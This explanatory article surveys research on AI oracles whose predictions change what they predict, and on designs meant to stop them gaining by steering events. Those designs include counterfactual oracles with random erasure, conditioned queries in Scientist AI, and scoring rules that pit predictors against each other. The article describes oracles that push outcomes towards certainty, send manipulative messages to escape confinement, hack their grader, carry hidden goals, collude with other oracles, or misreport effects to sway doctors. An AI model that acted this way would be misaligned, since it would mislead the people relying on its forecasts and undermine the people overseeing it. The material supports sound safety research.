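# Self-fulfilling predictions by AI oracles and how to avoid them

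## How a prediction can change what it predicts

An AI oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. It operates no machinery and spends no money, so people worried about powerful AI have often considered it comparatively safe to build. But people read its answers and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world this way, and preventing it from doing so would make the oracle useless.

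If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which could make the bank fail. A prediction is performative if it makes what it predicts more or less likely. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a route draws drivers to it and fills the road.

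An oracle's answer can change the event it predicts, which makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer. A system rewarded for accuracy may also do better by changing events than by describing them. Researchers have proposed asking the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, scoring predictions so that steering events earns no extra reward, and predicting the answer's effect while keeping that effect out of training.

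Scientist AI is one current plan for an oracle-like system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as an alternative to AI agents. It is a non-agentic system, meant to estimate how probable statements are without pursuing any goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a trained model, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Ordinary code around it, the Scaffold, withholds an answer if the Predictor's estimate of the added risk of harm is too high. The system may forecast what agents will do and what will follow from their actions, but it should never make a forecast in order to bring something about.

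### The reaction function

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the problem with fictional companies whose investors and customers read the oracle's forecasts. Suppose a company would earn a profit of b if nobody saw a forecast. Once the oracle announces a profit of x, the company earns

f(x) = 0.7b + 0.6x.

The rule f is the reaction function, which gives the outcome that follows each announced answer. If b = 6, an oracle may correctly work out that the company is heading for 6, but announcing 6 makes the forecast wrong because profit then rises to 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 doesn't help, since profit then rises to 8.88. A forecast x comes true only if x = 4.2 + 0.6x, and the only solution is 10.5. An answer that is still correct after it is announced is called a self-consistent answer, or a fixed point of f.

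So there are two defensible answers. The company will earn 6 if nobody hears a forecast and 10.5 if everybody hears the self-consistent one. An investor who asks only "what will the profit be?" hasn't said which one they want.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative public forecast would cause economic activity that made it wrong. The reply came in 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists in principle, provided that the reaction function is bounded and continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

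The proof is short for a single probability. Suppose the oracle announces a probability p, and let f(p) be the resulting probability of the event. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and at most 0 when p = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore be 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present this as a drawing exercise. It is impossible to join a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the right edge without lifting the pencil, leaving the square or touching the diagonal that runs up from the bottom left corner.

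The theorem proves that a correct answer exists but doesn't help the forecaster find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses that the forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. In the company example, if the public gave the announcement half as much weight, so that profit were 0.7b + 0.3x, the self-consistent answer would fall from 10.5 to 6. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question of existence to a general model of markets under uncertainty. It found that even in well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

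### When no answer comes true, and when several do

Many real decisions break the continuity condition because people act on thresholds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) mentions school counsellors, who often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed line. In an extreme version, the line is a 50% chance of graduating, and pupils graduate if and only if they get help. A forecast below 50%, such as 30%, then guarantees that the pupil graduates, while a forecast of 50% or more, such as 80%, guarantees that the pupil drops out. Every forecast from 0 to 1 is therefore wrong once the counsellor has read it.

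A forecaster can partly solve this problem by randomising. If it announces 49.9% for half of the pupils and 50% for the other half, half of them graduate, and the average forecast nearly matches the average outcome. Perdomo proves more generally that a learning algorithm can efficiently find randomised forecasts that agree with outcomes on average, across a large family of statistical checks, however the forecasts influence those outcomes. In the school, randomising helps only modestly, because anyone who sorts the pupils by their exact forecast will find that everyone given 49.9% graduated and no one given 50% did.

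In other cases, more than one prediction would be correct. In the bank example, suppose that announcing a probability p of a run leads to a run with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³. On this S-shaped curve, mild warnings calm people slightly and strong warnings alarm them, so announcing 40% produces a run with probability 35.2%, and announcing 60% produces one with probability 64.8%. The announced probability matches the resulting one at 0%, 50% and 100%. An oracle would be correct if it announced 0%, because nobody would panic, and equally correct if it announced 100%, because everybody would.

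Whether expectations fulfil themselves depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera contrasts "trackers", who do what they expect others to do and so cause bank runs, with "hermits", who do the opposite and cause traffic jams. When nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations fulfil themselves. A public prediction that everyone believes can then come true even where a forecaster working in private could not have got it right, so the forecaster needs credibility more than knowledge.

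### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning took up the subject in 2020, when Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave performative prediction a general mathematical form. They distinguished two things that a "best" prediction could mean. Write L(x, z) for the average loss, that is, the penalty for error, of forecast x when the outcomes are those that follow from announcing z. A forecast s is *stable* if no other forecast does better on the outcomes that s itself induces:

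L(s, s) ≤ L(x, s) for every x.

A forecast o is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss after its own influence has been counted:

L(o, o) ≤ L(x, x) for every x.

A forecast is stable if it best fits the outcomes that follow from making it. When predictions have no influence, a stable forecast is also the best possible one. A forecast that influences outcomes can be stable and still be poor, and nobody will notice from the data, because the outcomes it brings about never contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable forecasts to echo chambers.

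Perdomo gives an example in which the gap is as wide as possible. An event's probability is one percentage point above the announced forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is stable, and it is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it announces. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst of any forecast here, because the event's probability stays close to 50%. Announcing 0% instead lowers the event's probability to 1% and the average squared error to 0.01. Announcing 100% raises the probability to 99% and gives the same error of 0.01.

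The arithmetic behind this is a simple identity. If z is the forecast now in use, the loss of a new forecast x splits into two parts:

L(x, x) = L(x, z) + [L(x, x) − L(x, z)].

A forecaster can lower L(x, z) by fitting present conditions better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also lower the bracketed term by moving the world to a state in which its errors are smaller, which they call steering. The score shows only the sum of the two terms.

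"Optimal" is therefore a technical term, and an optimal solution may produce a result that nobody likes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that stable solutions can be far from optimal and developed methods for finding optimal ones directly. Perdomo goes further and argues that a good predictor in social settings has to steer outcomes, since the point of predicting disease is to prevent it. This is reasonable for a hospital's risk model, where people have chosen the outcome they want and can write it into the loss. The argument is much harder to accept for an oracle that answers questions about elections or wars and is rewarded only for accuracy.

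### Drift, steering and free choice

Three different dangers follow, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

*Drift* requires no motive. Suppose the oracle's operators retrain it regularly on recent results, and it forecasts whatever profit the company made last time. Its forecasts run 6, 7.8, 8.88, 9.53 and on towards 10.5, with the remaining gap shrinking to 0.6 of its size at each round. The forecasts settle in this case, and the 2020 work gave conditions that guarantee they will, the main one being that outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions. If the announcement had a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.6, the forecasts would climb without limit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists both failures of plain retraining: it may never converge, or it may converge to a stable point far from the optimum. One remedy in the survey is to slow the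 retraining down, which prevents large jumps between successive models.

*Steering* becomes a concern when training rewards accuracy measured after the announcement has had its effect. Bengio and colleagues warn that if an oracle maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions, good strategies "might involve making the world more predictable". This can cause harm. In the bank example, a prediction of 50% is self-consistent but has an average squared error of 0.25, while announcing 100% brings the error to zero and ruins the bank.

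An oracle that only tries to be right can still have a *free choice* of what to predict. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which several different predictions would each be correct if the oracle made them, so the oracle in effect chooses which one comes true. In the bank example, announcing 0% and announcing 100% both give an error of exactly zero. Unless the designers have fixed a rule for choosing in advance, the choice will depend on something other than accuracy, perhaps the starting point of the training or a hidden goal if the system has one. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues wanted their own design, Scientist AI, to have a single valid answer to each query.

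In 2019 Armstrong combined several of these effects in a small simulation. An oracle announces a number x between −5 and 5, and the outcome then varies randomly around an average of f(x). The loss is the squared error. Armstrong chose an f with two ordinary self-consistent answers, −2 and 4, and made outcomes much noisier at 4. He also added a "cheating" answer near 2.5, where the loss is zero, to represent an output that hacks the grading system or tricks the person in charge.

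The first version of the oracle ignored its own influence. It started from a random guess and then, for 10,000 steps, announced the average of all outcomes so far. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs, its forecasts drifted to 4, the noisier of the two self-consistent answers, and settled there with a loss of 16. In the other runs, they drifted to −5, the lowest number allowed, which is not self-consistent. They stayed there, with a loss of 9, because announcing −5 produced outcomes around −8. The reaction function would suggest a similar split, since forecasts move away from −2 on either side and 70% of the permitted range lies above −2. Learning increased the loss, which was lower in the early steps than after the forecasts had settled.

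A second version could announce only the 11 whole numbers. It tried them in turn for 1,000 rounds and then kept to whichever had the lowest average loss, so its choice now depended partly on how its announcements affected events. It reached a loss of 1 in every run. In 50.3% of runs it chose −2, which is self-consistent and slightly noisy. In the rest it chose −3, which is always followed by −4. Both forecasts get the same squared-error score, although −3 is always wrong by exactly one.

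The third version worked the same way but with 101 values, spaced a tenth apart. The finer grid contained a better legitimate answer, −2.5, with a loss of 0.25. It also contained the cheating answer, 2.5, which was the only one the oracle announced after the trial period. Armstrong had put it there by hand, so the result is no evidence of how often a real oracle would find such an answer. But allowing more possible answers, which an engineer would normally do to improve accuracy, was enough to let the oracle cheat.

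## Answering as if nobody will read the answer

Drift, steering and free choice all depend on the oracle's answer affecting the outcome used to grade it. If designers could grade every answer against an outcome it could not affect, the reaction function would be flat. The same outcome c would follow whatever the oracle announced, so f(p) = p would have exactly one solution, p = c. The steering term, L(x, x) − L(x, z), would be zero for every forecast, and the oracle could raise its score only by predicting more accurately. The designers wouldn't need to know how people react to forecasts, and the argument would hold however intelligent the oracle became.

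Armstrong and O'Rourke modelled a worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and could send at least one message that would get someone to release it from confinement, bringing it the highest possible reward. An oracle with an ordinary reward for accuracy would send that message. Its operators could prevent this by switching it off after every answer and destroying the answer unread. The oracle would then have no reason to manipulate anyone, but it would also be useless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore proposed the counterfactual oracle, whose operators do this only occasionally and reward it only on those occasions.

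### Random erasure and automatic grading

The operators ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle writes down an answer o. A random draw then triggers an erasure event E with a small probability, say 1 in 100. If E happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle a reward S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero, and the operators shut it down before reading the answer.

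The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. If S is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², the expected reward works out as

𝔼[R] = −P(E) × (Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)²).

The random draw fixes P(E), and the oracle can't change the mean or variance of F in erasure cases because nobody has read its answer. Only the last term depends on o, and it is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E], the expected value of F given that the answer stays hidden. Making erasure rarer shrinks the reward but doesn't change the best answer. Any other proper scoring rule has the same best answer.

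Suppose the bank from the earlier example has a 2% chance of a run if nobody hears a forecast. Under the old rule, announcing 100% earned a perfect score because the announcement caused the run. Under the new rule, the oracle is scored only when nobody hears its answer, so announcing 100% gives an average squared error of 0.98, while answering 2% gives about 0.02. A message that tricks the staff into releasing the oracle also earns no reward, because it works only if someone reads it, and the reward is then zero.

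The answer can be as long as the operators like. They can ask many questions in one session and add up the scores. They can also ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a scoring rule for this. When the oracle states the true probability of the outcome it names, its expected score rises with that probability, so it does best by naming the most likely outcome.

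They tested the idea in 2017 on 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast ran from 0 to 25. When people read the forecast, profits followed the self-confirming rule from the company example. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It took a company's identity as input, produced a profit forecast, and learned only from erased episodes. Its error fell to zero on those episodes but not on the forecasts that people read, because a company that would have earned b earns 1.3b once investors have seen a forecast of b. If the questions cover all the companies equally, that gap implies an average squared error of about 19. The experiment confirms the algebra, but it does not test the safety claim, because a network this small could not have manipulated anyone.

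The fourth oracle in Armstrong's 2019 simulation was of this kind. On each turn there was a 1 in 10 chance that the program would replace the oracle's forecast with 0 before the world reacted to it. Like the first version, the oracle announced the average of past outcomes, but it counted only turns when its forecast had been replaced. Its forecasts soon settled on 1, the average outcome after an announcement of 0. The cheating answer near 2.5 gave it no advantage, because that answer never reached the world on a turn that counted. On turns when the forecast was not replaced, announcing 1 produced outcomes that averaged 2. "No answer" also has to mean something definite. Here it meant that the public heard "0", and a different default would have given a different correct forecast.

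### Erasure as a choice of training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) restates the design in ordinary machine learning terms. An erasure means that the operators have picked this episode for training. On this reading, the design has three essential features. Training is supervised, so the system learns from correct answers, which must come from a process that the oracle's output cannot affect. Learning is online, so it continues for as long as the oracle is in use. Training episodes are chosen at random.

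The timing of that choice matters. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme that Paul Christiano had earlier proposed for supervising AI systems, in which people label a random subset of live cases, chosen only after the system has given its output. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well on those and differently on the rest. Historical data doesn't provide this assurance, because it may contain patterns that no longer hold. Online learning lets the oracle adjust as the world changes, although Dai warns that it may perform very badly while adjusting.

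The translation also exposes a practical problem, because a reward of zero for every answer that people read is harmless in the algebra, but a learning system might treat those zeros as evidence about which answers are good. In the discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant argued that the zeros could stop the oracle from learning the right thing, and another suggested skipping the learning step in those episodes. Skipping solves that problem, but training still takes many questions. If the operators erase 1 answer in 100, they must ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples, and they don't get to read the answers to those 1,000.

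### Putting the condition into the question

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to do without the erasures. Each query to their Scientist AI has a statement Y and a context X, and a user can put the condition that the answer will go unread into X. For example, a user could write, "Suppose that this output will be deleted at once and will affect nothing. How likely is a run on the bank?" The condition can be false, provided that it doesn't contradict what the system knows. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) had also based a counterfactual oracle on a world model that deliberately differs from the real world.

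Asking the oracle to assume that nobody will read its answer avoids the need to erase answers, but it also removes the direct check on their accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns from real cases in which its answer stayed hidden. When the condition is only hypothetical, accuracy depends on how well the system reasons about a situation that its data may never have contained.

Bengio and colleagues require a single valid answer to each query, so that no hidden process can choose among several. The definition of conditional probability usually guarantees one:

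P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X).

But if the system's data rule out X, both numbers on the right are zero. The ratio is then 0/0, and every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Suppose the system has learned that people always read its output. If someone asked it for the probability of a bank run given that nobody reads the output, it could answer 0%, 100% or anything in between. The system would then regain the free choice of answer that the query was meant to remove.

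A guardrail can reject queries whose premises are impossible. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it also reject queries whose premises are very unlikely, especially if harm could result, because the calculation becomes unstable. For example, if P(X) is one in a million and the true answer is 2%, an error of one in two million in P(X and Y) turns the answer into 52%. But for an oracle in daily use, "nobody will read this" is a very unlikely premise, so a strict guardrail might reject the queries that were supposed to be safe.

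Occasionally deleting real answers before anyone reads them would help. If the operators delete 1 answer in 100 at random, the premise that nobody reads the answer has a probability of 1%, and the system has seen real examples of it. Deleting at random also keeps the premise from being evidence of an emergency. If answers went unread only during emergencies, the system would rightly predict more bank runs when it assumed that nobody would read its answer.

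An answer can be correct on the assumption that nobody will read it and still do harm when people do. Bengio and colleagues would therefore run a second instance of Scientist AI to estimate whether showing people the first answer would cause harm or breach ethical constraints. A forecast that would sway an election, for instance, could be withheld. The second instance needs the reaction function to predict how people will respond, but it uses that prediction only to help decide whether to release the first answer, never to change it.

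*The Scientist AI*, a later white paper from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a different kind of query. It says that training should ask how likely an event would be if the system answered q, and should repeat the question with other values of q. The paper traces the idea to Armstrong and O'Rourke, but in this version no answer is deleted. The question is about a world that receives the answer q, so the correct reply is f(q), the value of the reaction function at q. How to evaluate such questions accurately is, according to the paper, an open problem. If several answers would each be accurate once given, it suggests choosing among them without regard to their consequences, for example by taking the one that commits to least about the future. Bengio and colleagues (2026) take the same approach and model released answers as interventions.

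### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if its answer were deleted, because anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false and already knew it when asking. Suppose a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will see the answer. It will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. A forecast that assumes nobody will see it describes a situation she was never going to be in. Heitzig adds that people consult oracles because they want the answers to influence them, so influence is not in itself a fault.

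How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* feared that forecasts could become arbitrarily wrong once people read them. The reply was that an oracle that isn't looking for self-confirming answers should have only small, accidental effects. The company example doesn't support this hope, because a forecast that wasn't chosen to be self-confirming is still followed by a profit 30% higher.

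A better reply is that people often need to know what will happen if they do nothing. In the extreme version of the school example, no forecast that the counsellor reads can come true. A counterfactual oracle still has a definite answer, which is that the pupil will drop out. The counsellor reads this and steps in, and the pupil graduates. The forecast didn't come true, but it correctly identified a pupil who needed help. Even in Heitzig's own proposal, the oracle reports a set of probabilities that always includes the one that would hold if it gave no information. But the objection still stands for the founder, who wants to know her actual chances.

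### Questions that nobody can grade unread

After an erasure, the automatic system must learn the right answer without anyone using the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this limits which questions the oracle can usefully be asked. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors will test the treatment when an erasure occurs. If they would test it only after an encouraging forecast, there is no result for grading the erased answer.

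Advice is even harder to grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a way to judge research funding advice from another of their designs, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of answers. The funder pays for the project the oracle recommends and for a second project picked at random, then compares them. This works because somebody acts on the recommendation, which erasure prevents. Long-term forecasts are also a problem, since a forecast about the next 30 years can't be graded until those years have passed. The hypothetical queries of Bengio and colleagues avoid these limits, but only because nobody checks each answer against an outcome.

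### More than one oracle

Operators will be tempted to repeat a question when its answer is erased, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle can foresee that a second one will get the same question, its best answer becomes the value of F in a world where people read the second oracle's forecast, rather than in a world without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers who studied how oracles might generalise from their training, think that operators are likely to break the rule in practice, perhaps by rephrasing a question or splitting it into parts. Each repetition lets the oracle's other answers influence the outcomes it learns from.

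A rival's oracle has the same effect. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other one. The two forecasts are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, where each predicts what would happen if people saw only the other.

Suppose two oracles forecast the earnings of the company that would earn 6 without any forecast, and the public reacts to either oracle in the same way. When the first oracle's answer is erased, people still read the second oracle's forecast o₂, so the first oracle learns to answer 4.2 + 0.6 × o₂. The second does the same with the first oracle's forecast. If erasures are very rare, both end up at 10.5, the self-consistent answer that the design was supposed to avoid. If each oracle loses 1 answer in 10, independently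 of the other, they settle at about 9.5, still well above 6.

The two companies could solve this by sharing one random draw, so that both oracles fell silent at the same time and both learned to answer 6. But rivals would have to cooperate, and everyone with a trusted oracle would have to join. A query could instead be about a world in which no oracle exists. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in such a world would want to build one, and that a world in which nobody could build one may be too different from ours to be informative. There are also no real cases from such a world to train an oracle on. Rubi and Johannes suggest a milder condition, in which a simple system with fixed forecasts replaces the oracle. The later work on Scientist AI leaves the general problem open, since Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave interacting Predictors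 to future work.

Armstrong also worries that capable oracles might cooperate without communicating, each giving answers that help the others score well. He proposes building an oracle that reasons as if every other oracle expected it to give a fixed default answer, so that it has nothing to offer in exchange for their help. He warns that this is a poor way to make decisions in general, and that a system built this way might try to make its successors reason differently.

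### What the model actually learns

The algebra identifies the answer that earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that aims at that answer for the intended reason. Wei Dai lists this among several unsolved problems and says it is wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to describe their designs as "both safe and useful". Another problem on the list is that if the oracle predicts a hostile party will control its training signal by the time the grade arrives, its best answer may be whatever that party will reward.

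Dai had first argued that a system couldn't cheat in a training episode if the grader only measured the distance between the answer and the correct value. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine, which a capable system might find a way to interfere with. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its error, "won't optimize for this behavior". He thought the danger was that the trained model might have acquired a different aim from the one that training rewarded.

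Dai then considered what the model should aim for. One model might try to make its answer close to the correct value, and another might try to make the grader record a low error. They behave identically until one gets a chance to tamper with the grader, so the designers can't tell them apart by their scores. Even the first model could reduce its error by changing the facts to match its answer. The designers need a model that minimises its error while treating the facts as beyond its influence, even when they aren't. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and withdrew the original claim.

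Rubi and Johannes discuss oracles that learn from historical records. No prediction in those records affected its own outcome, so the data fit both a model that ignores its influence and one that would use it. Even a model that answers questions about a hypothetical world may know that real people will read its answers. Rubi and Johannes compare it to someone who, when asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman, picks an answer to impress friends. They think a model that ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

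In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect better of Scientist AI. The system keeps no memory from one query to the next, so it has nowhere to store a plan. Its training also favours short explanations of the data, and a hidden goal makes an explanation longer. Each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely. This counts against elaborate hidden goals if the trained network comes close to the ideal calculation. Bengio and colleagues say the threat needs more research.

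## Scoring predictors so that steering does not pay

Several researchers would let people read every answer and instead redesign the reward so that an oracle scores highest by giving a forecast that stays correct after people read it.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster a score based on its forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster can never improve its expected score by reporting something other than its true belief, and *strictly proper* if any other report worsens its expected score. Squared error, or the Brier score, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Both guarantees assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

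### Why ordinary scoring rewards certainty

An invented case shows what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose that after a forecast p, an event has probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only self-consistent answer is 60%. The expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p².

Substituting 0.3 + 0.5p for f(p) makes the p² terms cancel, which leaves

expected loss = 0.30 − 0.10p.

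The expected loss falls steadily as the forecast rises. It is 0.24 for a forecast of 60% and 0.20 for a forecast of 100%, so an oracle that minimises its expected loss will announce 100%. This raises the true probability to 80%, so the forecast is 20 percentage points too high.

The same loss can be split into inaccuracy and unpredictability:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

If the oracle predicts 60%, the inaccuracy is 0 and the unpredictability is 0.24. If it predicts 100%, they are 0.04 and 0.16. The oracle scores better by predicting 100% because unpredictability falls by more than inaccuracy rises.

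Weaker influence makes the distortion smaller. If f(p) were 0.48 + 0.2p, the self-consistent answer would still be 60%, but the best-scoring forecast would be about 63%, which would make the true probability about 61%. If the slope of f were above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast would always be 0% or 100%.

### No proper scoring rule fixes this in general

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases, even where there is exactly one self-consistent answer. Let G(p) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is also p. For any strictly proper rule, the graph of G curves upwards, so some correct forecasts score higher than others. Suppose an event's probability almost matches whatever forecast is announced, but is pulled slightly towards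 one value, p*, so that only p* is self-consistent. A forecast with a higher G than p* will be nearly correct if the oracle announces it, so it will score better than p*.

These failures are also typical. Near a self-consistent answer, a small error lowers the score only by an amount proportional to its square, while a small shift in the event's probability changes the score in direct proportion. The oracle can therefore gain by exaggerating slightly, unless its influence or the slope of G is zero at that point. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for almost all smooth reaction functions, in a precise probabilistic sense, no self-consistent answer strictly between 0% and 100% gets the best score. The theorem doesn't cover the endpoints, and in the earlier bank example 0% and 100% are both self-consistent and score perfectly.

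They also limited how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. For two outcomes, the limit is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

Here f′ measures how strongly the event responds to the forecast, G′ how fast the reward changes with the forecast, and G″ how much a small error lowers the forecaster's reward. With squared error, the limit on the error is at most half the slope of f. In the invented case, that is 25 percentage points, and the actual error was 20.

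For yes-or-no questions, designers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the oracle's influence. They need a rule for which G′ is always small compared with G″, such as a suitable exponential curve. In the invented case, one such rule makes 62% the best forecast, and the true probability is then 61%. But this rule penalizes the same small mistake about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the stakes vary enormously under every rule with such a guarantee. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and warn that an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low.

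Such a rule also leaves the oracle preferring some self-consistent answers to others. In their bank example, the self-consistent probabilities of a run are 10%, 60% and 90%. The best-scoring answer is always 10% or 90%, whatever the bank's customers would want.

Even this partial solution fails with three or more outcomes. Some error remains under every proper rule, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to the strength of that influence. To see how large errors might be in practice, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions with five outcomes and found the best forecast for each under squared error. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to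 another. A quarter of these runs had distances above 0.138.

### Using many similar cases

If unpredictability is the part of the score that rewards steering, designers could subtract it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show how to do this when the same forecast p applies to n similar cases. If the event happens in a share s of them, the penalty is

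(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, this equals (p − f(p))², which measures only inaccuracy. In the invented case, the expected penalty is 0 for announcing 60% and 0.04 for announcing 100%, so the oracle no longer scores better by announcing certainty. Two cases are enough in principle, but an election or a war happens only once. Also, if several answers are self-consistent, they all get the same perfect score, so the oracle can still choose freely among them.

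Perdomo also relies on many cases, but gives up on minimising total error. The forecasts have to pass a list of checks. Each check is a function c(x, p) of what the forecaster knows about a case, x, and the forecast itself, p. The forecasts pass if the average of

c(x, p) × (y − p)

is close to zero for every check on the list, where y is the outcome. If c is always 1, the average forecast must match the average outcome, which was roughly the standard used in 1954. If c is 1 only for pupils from one neighbourhood whose forecasts were below 50%, the forecasts must be right on average for that group too.

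Before each forecast, one suitable algorithm weights its past errors, giving the most weight to those from similar cases and similar forecasts. It then picks a forecast at which the weighted errors add up to zero, if one exists, which keeps errors from building up in one direction. This works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also works however the public reacts. For each new case, the system uses one of its past versions, picked at random. Its error on the checks shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases.

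Forecasts that pass enough checks are stable, but Perdomo considers them undesirable when they stay near 50% even though steering would reduce the error, as in the earlier example. For an oracle, this seems more like an advantage, because the only way to do much better in that example is to push the event towards certainty. But calibration doesn't determine which self-consistent answer the forecasts should reach when there are several.

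### Asking about each possible action

A forecast often changes events by changing what one person decides. In such cases, that person can ask what would happen under each available action. In the extreme school example, no single forecast was correct once the counsellor had read it. But the pupil graduates with help and drops out without it, and forecasts of those two conditional outcomes stay correct whatever the counsellor does.

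But a predictor can still steer by misreporting what would happen under an action that nobody then takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, the doctors provide the extra care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.16. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the doctors withhold that care. The predictor's 90% forecast is then correct, with an expected squared error of 0.09, and nobody tests the false claim.

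Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable with a single predictor if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues extended the result to many of the ways forecasts can affect decisions. Other researchers have proposed rewarding the predictor according to how well things turn out, or sometimes choosing actions at random and adjusting the scores accordingly. Hudson objects that the first proposal requires people to specify everything they value, and that randomising over every action means sometimes taking terrible ones.

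### Paying predictors to beat one another

Hudson instead uses at least two predictors. Each gives probabilities for the outcomes of every possible action. The decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gave for it, and takes the action whose forecast is best. When the outcome is known, a strictly proper scoring rule scores each predictor's forecast for that action. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others.

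With two predictors, A and B, squared error, and a true probability q under the chosen action, A's expected reward is

(p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

The unpredictability q(1 − q) appears in both scores, so it cancels out. Choosing a more predictable action helps A and B equally, so neither gains an advantage from it. If B is honest about every action, A's expected score is at most zero, and A reaches zero only by being honest about the action taken.

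In the hospital, suppose both predictors claim that extra care leaves a 95% risk of death. The doctors withhold it, both predictors correctly forecast a 90% risk without it, and each gets zero. If B instead reports the true 20%, the doctors provide the care, B's expected reward is (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.5625, and A loses the same amount. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own report, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

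Hudson's main theorem is that, if all the predictors know the true probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew those probabilities too. With two predictors, this also holds for decision-makers who average the forecasts, under a mild condition on their preferences. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition provides the guarantee, though the rule may add payments that a predictor's own forecast can't affect. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

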